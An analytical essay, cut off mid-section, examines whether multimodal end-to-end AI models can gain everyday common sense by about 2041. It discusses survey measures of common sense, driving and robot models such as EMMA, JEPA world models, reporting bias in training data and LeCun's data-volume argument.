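# Whether today's multimodal AI models can gain a common-sense understanding of the everyday world within about fifteen years

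## What common sense is and what the fifteen-year claim says

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, common sense is the knowledge of objects, people and ordinary events that almost all adults have, and the ability to apply it without instruction. People rarely state this knowledge because they can count on one another to have it. Hosts rarely need to tell a guest that a full glass near the edge of a table may fall, and a driver who has stopped for a police officer's raised hand knows to keep waiting when a lorry briefly hides the officer.

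The fifteen-year claim is that end-to-end multimodal models can gain this understanding between late 2026 and about 2041. Multimodal models are neural networks trained on more than one kind of data, such as text, images, video, sound or recorded actions. In an end-to-end model, developers train the whole system to turn raw input, such as camera images, into an answer or an action, with no hand-designed stages in between. As stated, the claim is too vague to assess. "Common sense" covers several abilities that may not develop at the same time, adults disagree about what belongs to it, and "gain" could mean anything from passing a quiz to looking after a toddler.

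### A child, a hot pan and a doorbell

A man is frying onions while his three-year-old daughter stands by the cooker. The pan's handle is sticking out over the edge when the doorbell rings. He turns off the gas, pushes the pan to the back with its handle towards the wall, shouts "one minute", picks the girl up and goes to the door. This takes perhaps five seconds, and he would be surprised if anyone asked him to justify it.

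He has still used a good deal of knowledge, some of it about objects. Turning off the gas stops the flame, but the oil can still burn skin some minutes later. The handle works as a lever, so a child who pulls it will tip the oil towards herself. The pan also stays hot while he is in the hall and cannot see it.

Some of it is about what people want. The caller wants something, such as a signature or a chat, and will probably wait half a minute before leaving. The girl wants to see what is sizzling. She doesn't want to hurt herself, but she doesn't connect the sizzling with pain, so he can't rely much on her promise not to touch the pan. If he leaves her there, she will either follow him or reach up.

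Social rules matter too. People expect someone to answer a doorbell fairly soon, though they forgive lateness. Opening the door with a child on one hip offends nobody. Other adults would blame him for leaving a small child alone with hot oil, even if no harm came of it.

None of this settles what he should do. He also has to see that the position of the handle matters, that the song on the radio doesn't, and that the usual rule about answering promptly gives way here. Changing one fact can change the sensible action. If the daughter is fourteen, he asks her to stir. If the pan is cold, he just goes. If the caller is shouting that the roof is on fire, he takes the girl and gets out. The general truths about handles, burns and callers hold in all these cases, so no list of them, however long, would pick out the right action. Choosing the right action takes contextual judgement, which means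 seeing which features of a particular situation matter and acting on them, including when a usual rule should give way.

The father needs very little of what schools and universities teach. He can move the pan without a burns surgeon's knowledge of which injuries need a graft, or a physicist's ability to reason formally from the length of the handle to the force that tips the pan. Douglas Lenat and colleagues, whom *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* quotes, described common sense as what an encyclopedia would assume its reader already knew, for instance that an object cannot be in two places at once. The same paper quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, complaining that programs could beat people at chess and diagnose heart attacks, yet no machine could make a bed or babysit.

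Definitions in the field tend to stress either the knowledge or its use. Stankovic (2026), in *Can (Should) We Incorporate Common Sense Into AI/ML Solutions?*, gives one of each, defining common sense as self-evident truths and as intuitive reasoning about everyday situations. The kitchen example requires both, and the distinction between them is not sharp. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", observed in a 1984 paper that one programmer can write down as a fact what another builds in as a method of reasoning. A few writers use the term more broadly. Latapie (2025), in *Common Sense Is All You Need*, attributes common sense to all animals. That usage covers the hot pan but leaves out the caller, the promise and the blame.

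### From written facts to learned models

The idea of giving a machine common sense is nearly as old as AI. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed a program named the advice taker, which people would improve by telling it things in a formal language instead of rewriting its code. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. In his example, someone sitting at a desk at home needs to get to the airport. The program was to deduce, from premises about where things are and what walking and driving do, that the person should walk to his car.

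In *Discussion of the Paper*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper, that the traveller might do better to cancel the flight, and that the argument left out the time. His main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory would have to find the few relevant to the problem in front of it, and he did not think any program could do this for every problem it might meet. McCarthy replied that the example served only to study the kinds of reasoning involved, and that it would be easy to add complexity once the conceptual difficulties were solved at this small scale.

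The contextual judgement that Bar-Hillel had asked for did not prove easy to achieve, and the closely related frame problem still divides philosophers and AI researchers. For several decades, most of the effort went into writing down common-sense knowledge. Pat Hayes set out to formalise everyday physics, including the behaviour of liquids, in essays such as "The Naïve Physics Manifesto". Lenat's project Cyc, begun in 1984, had staff enter everyday facts and rules by hand in a form that a computer could use. Meanwhile, programs that held specialist knowledge did well in their own fields, but McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, described them as "brittle" and hard to extend because they lacked knowledge that every adult has. His examples included MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections. It had no information about the doctor, so it could not take account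 of what the doctor would do with its advice.

With learned models, developers no longer write down facts such as that oil stays hot. They train a network on a vast amount of data and hope that it learns this regularity and millions of others. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who are critical of this hope, tell this history in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*. Writing in late 2024, they complained that each new model stopped making its predecessor's mistakes about the physical world but made other ones. Their examples are weak evidence about current models because they come from systems that have since been replaced several times. But the pattern they allege would be just as worrying in a better model, and only tests on new situations can confirm or refute it.

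Stankovic, whose article appeared in August 2026, doubts that any method will yield a general solution. He argues that common sense depends on culture, age, place, time, current events, mood and more, and that these factors interact, so the number of cases grows exponentially. For example, a system with information about gravity may conclude that a dropped object will fall quickly to the ground, and be wrong because the person who dropped it is scuba diving or because the object is a feather on a windy day. He offers this as a postulate, not a proof. It seems to rule out human common sense too, since adults face just as many cases and manage, evidently without going through them all. The argument counts against any plan to list the cases in advance, but it leaves open whether a trained network can do whatever people do instead.

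### How far people agree

People often define common sense as what all sensible people know. The Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania points out in *How "Common" is Common Sense?* that this definition is circular, because the only way to tell who is sensible is to see who has common sense. Two of the lab's members, Whiting and Watts, avoided this circularity by running a survey. In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024), they collected 4,407 short claims and had 2,046 people each rate 50 of them, chosen at random. Raters said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would.

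Each claim gets two scores from the raters' answers. If *p* is the share of raters who agree with the claim, its consensus is *c* = 2|*p* − ½|, which is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they all agree or all disagree. Its awareness, *a*, is the share of raters who correctly predict the majority's view. The claim's "commonsensicality" is the geometric mean √(*ca*), so it is high only if both scores are high. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025), 19 of the 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country" agreed with it and 21 expected others to agree, giving it a consensus of 73%, an awareness of 95% and a commonsensicality of 83%. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so its consensus was 14%.

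Plain factual claims about the physical world scored highest. The raters' race and politics made little difference, according to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality a novel approach to thinking about common sense and measuring it*. Whiting and Watts also asked what share of people give the same answers to a given share of the claims. In *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides on their paper, Liu (2024) reports that about 8% of people share a quarter of the claims and almost nobody shares half. Those figures are based on 50 selected claims and use a statistical model to predict the answers people had not given. The predictions tended to overstate agreement.

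I think these numbers are less damaging to a human standard than they look. Requiring identical answers over many claims is strict: someone who sides with the majority nine times in ten, independently on each claim, will match it on twelve claims in a row only about 28% of the time. The mix of claims also matters. According to the journal version of Nguyen and colleagues' paper, 709 of the 4,407 claims were aphorisms and 668 came from political campaign emails, together nearly a third. People invoke common sense in such places when they want to persuade someone. Disagreement over "Rudeness is the weak man's imitation of strength" isn't evidence that people disagree about how hot oil behaves.

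Disagreement about conduct is harder to dismiss. Stankovic reports that agreement in the survey was in the 80% range for simple matters such as facts about technology, but near 50% for matters centred on human behaviour and social norms. He asks why anyone should pay for common sense in a machine if people cannot agree that the machine has it. He describes the participants as judging the outputs of AI systems, but they were rating written claims, so the survey does not directly measure how people would judge a machine's behaviour. Still, half of the kitchen example consists of manners, obligations and guesses about other people, where agreement is weakest.

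People disagree too much about common sense for there to be a single human level of performance. When Nguyen and colleagues randomly split their raters into two halves and scored every claim separately in each, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also cite audits of common-sense tests in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. They therefore compare each model with the spread of human scores. Of the 35 language models they tried, 25 scored below the median person, and the best scored higher than 64.5% of people. This method of comparison is worth keeping, but the ranking itself is a poor guide to ability, since most of the models are old and a small one from an earlier generation did about as well as a version of GPT-4.

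So a human standard has to be a range for a stated population. The raters here were English-speaking US residents on an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and a rule about doorbells may not hold elsewhere. On physical matters the range is narrow, and "almost all adults" is a fair description. On social matters, the workable test is whether other adults who saw the whole situation would accept what was done. Several actions can pass this test, so the father could also have ignored the bell.

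### Three readings of "achieved"

Under one reading of the fifteen-year claim, a model has common sense when it answers questions about everyday situations as well as ordinary adults do. For example, if it is shown a photograph of a man in a kitchen and asked what he should do, adults would accept its answers as often as they accept each other's.

The acting reading requires sensible behaviour in unfamiliar everyday settings, as often as ordinary adults manage it. For example, a robot in a kitchen that appears nowhere in its training data, with a different cooker and a different child, has to move the pan before the child gets to it. A system that can describe the right action may still fail to notice the handle while it is busy with something else, or notice it too late. The standard allows occasional mistakes, since parents also sometimes leave pans within reach.

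The unsupervised reading also requires someone to have shown that the system acts this well, and well enough to do its intended job with nobody watching. McCarthy (1983) explains in *What is common sense and what programs need it* why this is a separate requirement. Until programs have general common sense, he wrote, a person has to use their own to decide whether a program is usable in a given situation. A parent who goes out can't supply judgement the robot lacks, so they need grounds for believing that it lacks none that matters. An average as good as an adult's might not be enough, because a robot that occasionally hands the hot pan to the child is more dangerous than one that burns the onions equally often.

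A forecast is nearly useless unless the forecaster states which reading they are using. Someone who expects success by 2030 and someone who expects none by 2041 may not disagree, if the first means passing quizzes and the second means looking after children.

### The four conditions

On the unsupervised reading the claim needs four premises, each of which has to hold by about 2041.

1. Data: the text, images, video and recorded actions that developers can obtain contain the knowledge that adults use in ordinary life, or enough traces of it for training to recover the rest.
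2. Generalisation: training on those data yields a model that applies the knowledge correctly in situations unlike the ones in the data.
3. Cost: developers can pay for the data, the computing and the machines that this takes.
4. Validation: someone can gather evidence that the finished system behaves acceptably often enough for its intended use.

Only the unsupervised reading includes the validation condition. The acting reading would be true if a robot acted as sensibly as an adult in every kitchen in the country, even if no one had established that it did. Anyone who asserts the answering or the acting reading still needs some evidence, but only about typical performance, and a few hundred well-chosen situations may provide much of it. Whether it is safe to leave a machine alone with a child depends on rare failures, and a few hundred situations provide very little evidence about those.

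The other three conditions apply to every reading, but they are harder to meet on some than on others. The answering reading may need no recorded actions and needs no robots, so its data and cost conditions are far easier to meet. Its generalisation condition is also easier, because a wrong answer doesn't itself cause a physical accident. The acting reading requires all three in full.

Four premises that each look likely can make an unlikely conclusion. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them as independent should give all four together about 41%. But the premises are not independent, and the dependence mostly helps the claim, because money buys data and a model that generalises well needs less of it. That person's estimate should therefore be higher, though nobody can calculate with confidence by how much. Someone else might think one premise nearly certain and another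 nearly hopeless, in which case the conclusion depends mainly on the hopeless one.

The premises support the claim that today's multimodal models can gain common sense, not that they will. Developers might be able to build such a system but never do so, or a government might forbid its use. If a premise is false, machines might still gain common sense by another route, because the claim concerns only one. Stankovic favours a different route, which combines a learned model with formal rules and methods for withdrawing a conclusion when new facts arrive. Such a system might handle the kitchen even if a model trained end to end never does.

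## End-to-end multimodal models and what counts as current

To build an end-to-end model, developers choose the training data, the network and a measure of error, and a computer then adjusts the network to reduce that error. Models that look alike from the outside can differ a good deal in what they are trained to predict and in how their errors are measured.

### From words and pixels to a trained model

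A neural network works on numbers, so text and pictures must first be converted into them. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each one with a vector (a row of numbers). For images, a common method is to cut the picture into small squares and use a learned function to turn the colours in each square into a vector of the same length as those for words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, gives 196 image tokens. The network can then process a photograph and a question about it as one sequence. Ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second would give 47,040 tokens at this rate, so developers usually reduce the computation by compressing the frames or keeping only a few.

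Pretraining comes next, on a vast and mostly unsorted collection of data. Given the start of a sequence, the network assigns a probability to every token that could follow. After "He turned off the gas a minute ago, so the oil was still", a good model gives "hot" a high probability. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them) would affect the error, shifts them all slightly to reduce it, and goes on to the next batch. People don't have to label the data, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text.

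The same method works for a model that takes images V and a text prompt T and answers with the tokens o₁ to oₙ. The probability of the whole answer is a product,

P(O | T, V) = P(o₁ | T, V) × P(o₂ | o₁, T, V) × … × P(oₙ | o₁, …, oₙ₋₁, T, V)

and training minimises the sum of the negative logarithms. In many such models the error covers only the text. The network receives the photograph of the cooker but has to predict only words about it, so nothing in the training directly requires it to work out what the cooker will look like in three seconds. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta for 12 years, has a related complaint. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), he objects that a language model meets the world only through text, or through images turned into tokens and mixed with text. The conversion to tokens is probably the lesser problem, since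 a vector can hold all the colour values in a small square. What the model has to predict matters more.

Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller set of examples that developers chose for a purpose, such as good answers to questions or recordings of careful driving. The model still learns to reproduce the examples. Reinforcement learning doesn't require recorded right answers, but someone must be able to write a procedure for scoring the model's outputs. The model produces an answer or an action, the scoring procedure gives it a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

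*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how driving companies combine imitation with reinforcement learning. The model first imitates recordings of competent human drivers. It learns natural lane positioning and polite merging, but handles rare events poorly because the recordings contain few of them and people react to them inconsistently. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for safety margins, smoothness and needing less human intervention, partly in simulated scenes such as another car suddenly cutting in. Nebot and Berrio Perez think this second phase can make models safer than human drivers, though they name reward design, the realism of the simulation and computing power as obstacles. For common sense, reward design looks like the hardest of these obstacles. A program can measure the gap to the car in front, but nobody has a formula for whether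 the father was right to keep the caller waiting, and adults would not all agree on the answer.

### EMMA, a driving model that writes its plan as text

In 2024 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published a research model that shows this recipe at work. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, started from Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, a small version of Google's multimodal model, and fine-tuned it on driving. The inputs are video from cameras around the car, a route instruction such as "turn left", and the car's own recent positions. The output is its future positions:

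O = G(T_intent, T_ego, V)

Here G is the fine-tuned Gemini model, T_intent the route instruction, T_ego the past positions, V the video and O the planned path. Everything except the video is plain text. In one published example, the car is at 0.0, 0.0, the instruction is to go straight, and the prompt lists ten positions from roughly the last two seconds, with speeds and accelerations. The model answers with 25 pairs of numbers, from "0.83, 0.01" to "31.83, 0.22", which give the metres forward and sideways for every fifth of a second. These positions imply that the car speeds up from about 4 metres a second to about 8.5. Other software turns the planned positions into steering and acceleration.

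Hwang and colleagues wrote positions as ordinary text rather than special tokens because they expected text to make better use of what Gemini had already learned. Training minimises the usual next-token error, with the car's recorded later positions as the right answer, so the drives need no human labels. This error does not directly measure how far a predicted position is from the recorded one. If each digit is a token, a model that gives the right digit a probability of 0.1 receives the same penalty whether the wrong digit it rates most likely would put the car one metre off or eight. The researchers measured the distance in metres only when they tested the plans.

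Pretraining on general data seems to have helped EMMA a little. On nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short drives, its planned positions were on average 0.32 metres from the recorded ones, against 0.37 metres for the same network without Gemini's pretraining. But nuScenes is a weak test. Ego-MLP, a simple network that works from the car's own motion without seeing the road, averaged 0.35 metres, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating the past path is enough for many of the scenes. Waymo reports a more suggestive example, in which EMMA yielded to a dog although nobody had trained it to detect dogs. One would hope to get that kind of knowledge from pretraining, but this is a single case.

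A further version of EMMA writes a rationale along with its plan. The rationale has four parts:

- a description of the scene, including the weather and the lanes
- the critical objects and their coordinates, for instance a pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]
- what those objects are doing and may do next
- a driving decision from a list of twelve, such as "Brake, then keep low speed."

The model planned 6.7% better with the last three parts than with none. The driving decision alone improved planning by 3.0% and the critical objects alone by 1.5%, but the scene description alone did not improve it.

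Hwang and colleagues found that, by the end of training, it made no significant difference whether the model wrote the rationale before or after the positions, which suggests that thinking first is not why it drives better. Software had also worked out the "decision" in each training example from the recorded car's later speeds, so the most useful part of the rationale was a rough summary of the answer. Writing the rationale may help train the model, but it is poor evidence that the model can give its reasons for braking.

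The EMMA paper lists substantial limits. The model processes at most four frames, so if a lorry hides the police officer for longer than those frames cover, the raised hand is no longer in the video input. It uses no laser or radar sensors, which measure distance better than cameras do. It is slow, and a faster variant reached three plans a second partly by leaving out the rationale. Nothing guarantees that the rationale, or the list of objects the model reports, will agree with the path it plans. Comparing a plan with a recorded drive also doesn't show what would have happened if the car had followed the plan. Finding that out requires closed-loop simulation, in which the surroundings react to the car, and generating realistic camera images for it takes a lot of computing.

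Waymo presented EMMA as research, and its robotaxis do use laser and radar. Elsewhere, the approach has reached cars on sale. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who are enthusiastic about Tesla, report that version 12 of Tesla's driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network in 2024. They say Nvidia and Rivian have since set out plans for similar systems, with a person supervising. *From Words to Worlds* (Shimel, 2026) lists Waymo among about a dozen companies now building world models, which predict how a scene will change and not just where one car will go.

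### Predicting movements, frames or descriptions

EMMA is closely related to the vision-language-action models that control robots, which developers make by further training a vision-language model to output movements. RT-2, a 2023 robot model that Hwang and colleagues cite, also writes its actions as text. During this training, the model predicts the next movement in a recorded demonstration from the camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". If the movements are tokens, training minimises next-token error. Other versions output continuous values and minimise a squared error. In both cases, this stage trains the model to copy the demonstrator, and the error does not measure what happens to the cup.

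Because recorded demonstrations are scarce and video is plentiful, the video company Runway trains on video first and lets robot makers adapt the result to their machines, as Germanidis explains in *Runway*. (Runway sponsors the newsletter that carried the essay.) A video generator used as a world model takes the frames so far, usually with an action or a description of one, and predicts the next frames. Many generators learn by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real video and the network estimates that noise. The error is the squared difference between the estimate and the added noise. To produce a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps.

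Fortune (2026) traces much of today's work on world models to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent learned to dodge fireballs in a video game by practising in a simulation generated by a neural network. Odyssey-3, a generator that the Californian company Odyssey opened to the public in 2026, learned from internet video, recordings of games with the players' key presses, and physics simulators. It produces video of the future rather than actions, and Inc. Russia reports that developers connect it to a specialised controller for each use, such as a robot arm or a drone, to turn its predictions into commands.

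LeCun thinks that predicting pixels is a mistake. In an interview reported by The Next Web, he argues that when a camera turns across a room, no model can predict exactly what will come into view, so a model that has to predict every pixel produces a blurry average. For example, if a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the guess with the smallest expected squared error is 0.5, which is grey. This argument applies only to models that output a single best guess, because a generator that starts from noise can produce a sharp picture of one possible room, and of a different room on the next run. His objection that predicting pixels wastes computing power still holds. In Financial Express's example of a car on a tree-lined street, a generator uses computing power on the motion of every leaf, though no driver's plan depends on it.

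LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of the next moment instead of its pixels. One network, the encoder E, turns the present frames x into a list of numbers, and it or a near copy does the same for the following frames y. A second network, the predictor F, takes the first description and an action a, and estimates the second description. Training minimises the distance between the estimate and the encoder's own description of what came next, for instance

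‖F(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

so neither network ever has to draw a leaf. There is a catch, because the encoder could bring this error to zero by giving every scene the same description. Developers therefore add safeguards, such as a penalty when the descriptions vary too little.

AMI Labs, which LeCun founded to develop this approach, says its models ignore unpredictable details, but some unpredictable details matter. In the father's kitchen, the paths of the oil droplets and his daughter's next step are both hard to predict, but the droplets' paths are mostly irrelevant, while her next step matters more than anything else in the room. The design alone doesn't ensure that training will keep the child in the model's description and drop the droplets.

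To act, a JEPA system can try out sequences of actions in the predictor and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to a goal. LeCun regards this as a safety feature. In an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, he said that such systems can, by construction, only accomplish the goals they have. Much of the difficulty then lies in specifying the goal. A robot whose only goal is to answer the door will leave the pan where it is. AMI Labs also plans to add guardrails, but someone would have to write or train one that keeps small children safe from hot pans.

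### Three meanings of "current"

The fifteen-year claim is about today's kind of model, and "today's" can mean at least three things. Under the narrowest reading, it covers only models released by late 2026. Zvi, in *AI #195*, names Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon among the newest. A released model's parameters stay fixed unless someone fine-tunes it, so researchers could find out fairly soon by testing whether these models have common sense, and waiting until 2041 would add little. Hardly anyone who makes the claim can mean this, since they expect most of the improvement to come from more training.

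A second reading covers models trained by the same method at larger scale, with pretraining by prediction followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but with more data, bigger networks and longer video. EMMA provides some evidence that scale would help. Its error on test drives was still falling when the researchers used their whole collection of 24 million driving scenarios, though lower error on that test is very different from good judgement in an unfamiliar kitchen. This reading also allows for fixes to current models' limitations. EMMA's four-frame limit, for example, looks more like a matter of computing demands and speed than a flaw in the training method, since Gemini 1.5, another model from 2024, accepted millions of tokens.

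The broadest reading of "current" includes any learned successor, whatever it is trained to predict. It excludes only systems that depend on hand-written knowledge, such as the combination with formal rules that Stankovic favours. This makes the claim much easier to satisfy, but if it came true, we might learn almost nothing about the models people use today.

AMI Labs shows how much depends on which models count as current. LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence and offered JEPA as a better one, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He therefore doubts the current recipe but is optimistic about a successor. Financial Express reports that investors have put $1.03 billion into the company and expect a product it can sell in about five years. That would be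 around 2031, well inside the fifteen-year window. There is little to judge so far, since Michael Rabbat, one of the founders, said at a recent conference that the company was still doing research. Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* adds that it has no plans to announce products or dates.

Suppose that in 2036 a robot with an AMI model moves hot pans away from children in unfamiliar kitchens as reliably as adults do. This would be strong evidence for the claim on the broadest reading and irrelevant on the narrowest. On the same-recipe reading, AMI's success would change nothing if token predictors and video generators could do the job too. If they had failed despite far more money and data, it would be strong evidence against the claim, because it would show that a machine could learn the task and that their recipe was probably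 the obstacle. An AMI failure would be less informative, since JEPA might fail for reasons that don't affect its rivals.

The same-recipe reading is the most useful of the three, but it needs a boundary, and a reasonable one is the error that pretraining minimises. Token predictors, vision-language-action models and video generators count as current because they are all trained to match recorded data, whether words, movements or frames. Many generators work mostly on compressed video, but they also count because developers train the compression to reproduce the original frames. A JEPA model is a successor because it is trained to match representations that its own encoder produces. Training it on video and actions would make it multimodal, but adding a planner that searches through possible actions might mean the whole system isn't end-to-end, since the planner is a hand-designed stage.

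Some systems will straddle this boundary. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs video from it, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). Because its developers can check the video against what really happened, it seems closer to the generators than to JEPA. A robot that joined a large language model to a JEPA predictor would be harder to classify. Its developers could retrain it without the JEPA part and measure how much worse it became, as Hwang and colleagues did with one ingredient of Gemini's pretraining. If the retrained robot left the pan within the child's reach, the original robot's success would not support the same-recipe claim.

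## Whether text, images and video contain the knowledge

The world's regularities leave traces in what people write and film. Hot oil burns skin, so recipes warn cooks about it, characters in novels scald themselves, and first-aid leaflets explain how to treat the burns. A model that predicts the next word does better if it captures whatever makes some words more likely than others. For an ideal predictor, this follows from how error is measured. The error is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and it is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the actual frequencies. Capturing any regularity that affects the text, however faintly, therefore reduces the error. A similar result holds for models that predict video.

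This is the main argument for the data condition, and it has limits. Learning a regularity cannot reduce the prediction error if the regularity makes no difference to the data. Real predictors are also far from ideal, and may achieve most of the reduction in error through shortcuts, such as how often "hot" appears near "oil". Shortcuts are mainly a problem for the generalisation condition. The data condition fails only if some of what adults know leaves too few traces in the data for any feasible training to recover it.

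A model's successes are better evidence than its failures of whether its training data contain common-sense knowledge. If a model trained on a set of recordings learns that hidden objects still exist, either the recordings contained that fact or the developers built it in. If the model fails to learn it, the recordings may still contain the fact, and the model may be too weak to extract it.

### What people leave unsaid

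Because so much common sense goes unstated, text gives a distorted picture of ordinary life. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured this distortion in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by 15 to 1. People mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile. Some knowledge, such as that nobody can walk through a wall, is hardly ever stated.

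These counts are a serious problem for the programs that Gordon and Van Durme were discussing, which collected statements from text and often treated frequent ones as more reliable. But Gordon and Van Durme also point out that people reveal their expectations indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" presupposes that dropped glasses often break. A next-word predictor can use such clues without anyone programming it to look for them. The likely continuation of "I dropped the glass, and it" is "broke", while the likely continuation of "I dropped the glass, but it" is "didn't break". A model that gets both right has captured the expectation that dropped glasses often break, though neither sentence states it.

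It is harder to learn from text how often everyday events happen. People are more likely to mention a dropped glass if it breaks than if it bounces, so a model may greatly overestimate how often dropped glasses break. Text contains some corrections, such as published accident statistics, but nobody publishes statistics on how long visitors wait for someone to answer the door.

Images help, because a photograph of a bedroom shows that the poster is above the bed even if nobody mentions it. But the model's training must reward it for using that information. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied OpenCLIP, a family of models that learn by matching pictures to their captions, and LAION, the collection of web images they learn from. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions used a spatial phrase such as "left of" to describe something visible in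 the picture, while 3.2% contained the word "black". When the models had to choose which of four captions gave the right position of two household objects, all five sizes of model scored between 26.0% and 30.6%, where guessing would give 25%. Neither larger models nor more training pictures improved the results.

The paper's title is too strong, since Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 98.5% on the same test. Google doesn't disclose what it trained the model on, so it may have collected data for the purpose. Such data seem easy to get. Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 photographs under ordinary instructions, and only two captions mentioned something absent. When the instructions asked for absences, 52 did. People leave these things out from habit but will mention them if asked. No one can ask for every piece of common sense, but a model that has to predict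 the picture itself depends much less on captions. Some evidence also suggests that pictures add knowledge. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) reports that web captions omit expected colours too, so better text doesn't explain why models trained with images did well on questions about visual properties.

Video also has a reporting bias. People film birthdays and accidents, but they rarely film a glass sitting on a table all afternoon. Dashcams and head-mounted cameras reduce this bias because they keep recording even when nothing notable happens.

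### The octopus on the cable

A different objection is that even complete and unbiased text would not be enough. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. They define form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between these and something outside the language, such as what a speaker intends.

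In their best-known thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. Then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what to do, as she has only some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it cannot work out what she should do.

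The octopus, however, has not only had no contact with life on land but has also read only two people's messages, which presumably said little about bears. If it had read a library with thousands of accounts of bear attacks, it could probably send back useful advice. Bender and Koller could answer that it still wouldn't grasp what "bear" means, and they may be right. But on the answering reading, the fifteen-year claim requires only answers that adults would accept.

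The objection has more force on the acting reading, because an octopus that had to use the sticks itself would need to recognise a bear. Images and video help here, since a model that learns from photographs of bears as well as sentences about them is no longer trained only on form. Bender and Koller's conclusion therefore doesn't apply to it directly. But it still can't learn from a photograph how heavy a stick is.

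### Counting a four-year-old's bytes

Yann LeCun has a numerical argument that text is too small a source. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out an early version of it. A large language model reads about 10¹³ tokens, at roughly 2 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has about a million nerve fibres running from each eye, each of which LeCun takes to carry 10 bytes a second:

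Text: 10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

Child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has received nearly 60 times as much data as the text contains, though LeCun gives the figure as 50. The text would still take a person 170,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day.

The ratio depends heavily on LeCun's figure of 10 bytes. Common estimates of how much information the optic nerves carry range from 1 to 10 megabits a second, far below the 160 megabits that his figure implies. At those rates the child receives between 0.7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹³ bytes in total, or about a third to three and a half times as much as the text contains. LeCun's estimate for text is also larger in the version that The Next Web reports. It puts all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, which is more than the child receives at any of the lower rates.

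LeCun accepts that video is highly redundant but considers this an advantage, because a model can learn to predict one part of a scene from another only if the parts are related. This is a fair point, but redundancy also makes the number of bytes a poor measure of how much there is to learn. For example, at LeCun's rate, a baby looking at a white ceiling for an hour receives 72 gigabytes of data, almost all of it redundant.

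People blind from birth are a stronger counterexample. They receive none of the visual data in LeCun's sum, yet they grow up to know that pans burn, that a cup left in another room is still there and that callers don't like to wait, so visual data can't be necessary for common sense. But blind children also handle objects, hear what happens and move around, so their case doesn't show that text would be enough. It suggests that interacting with things that respond may matter more than the amount of data.

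LeCun's comparison counts only against text, and developers have plenty of video. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) examined a model whose training data included over 1.73 million hours of video, more than 100 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake. If the amount of visual experience were what mattered, the model should easily match a small child's grasp of everyday objects.

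### What infants may start with

Children may need so little experience because they start with some knowledge. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have core knowledge, a small set of inborn systems for representing things such as objects, other agents, number and space. Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds looked longer when a screen seemed to swing through the space where a hidden box stood, as if they expected the box to still be there.

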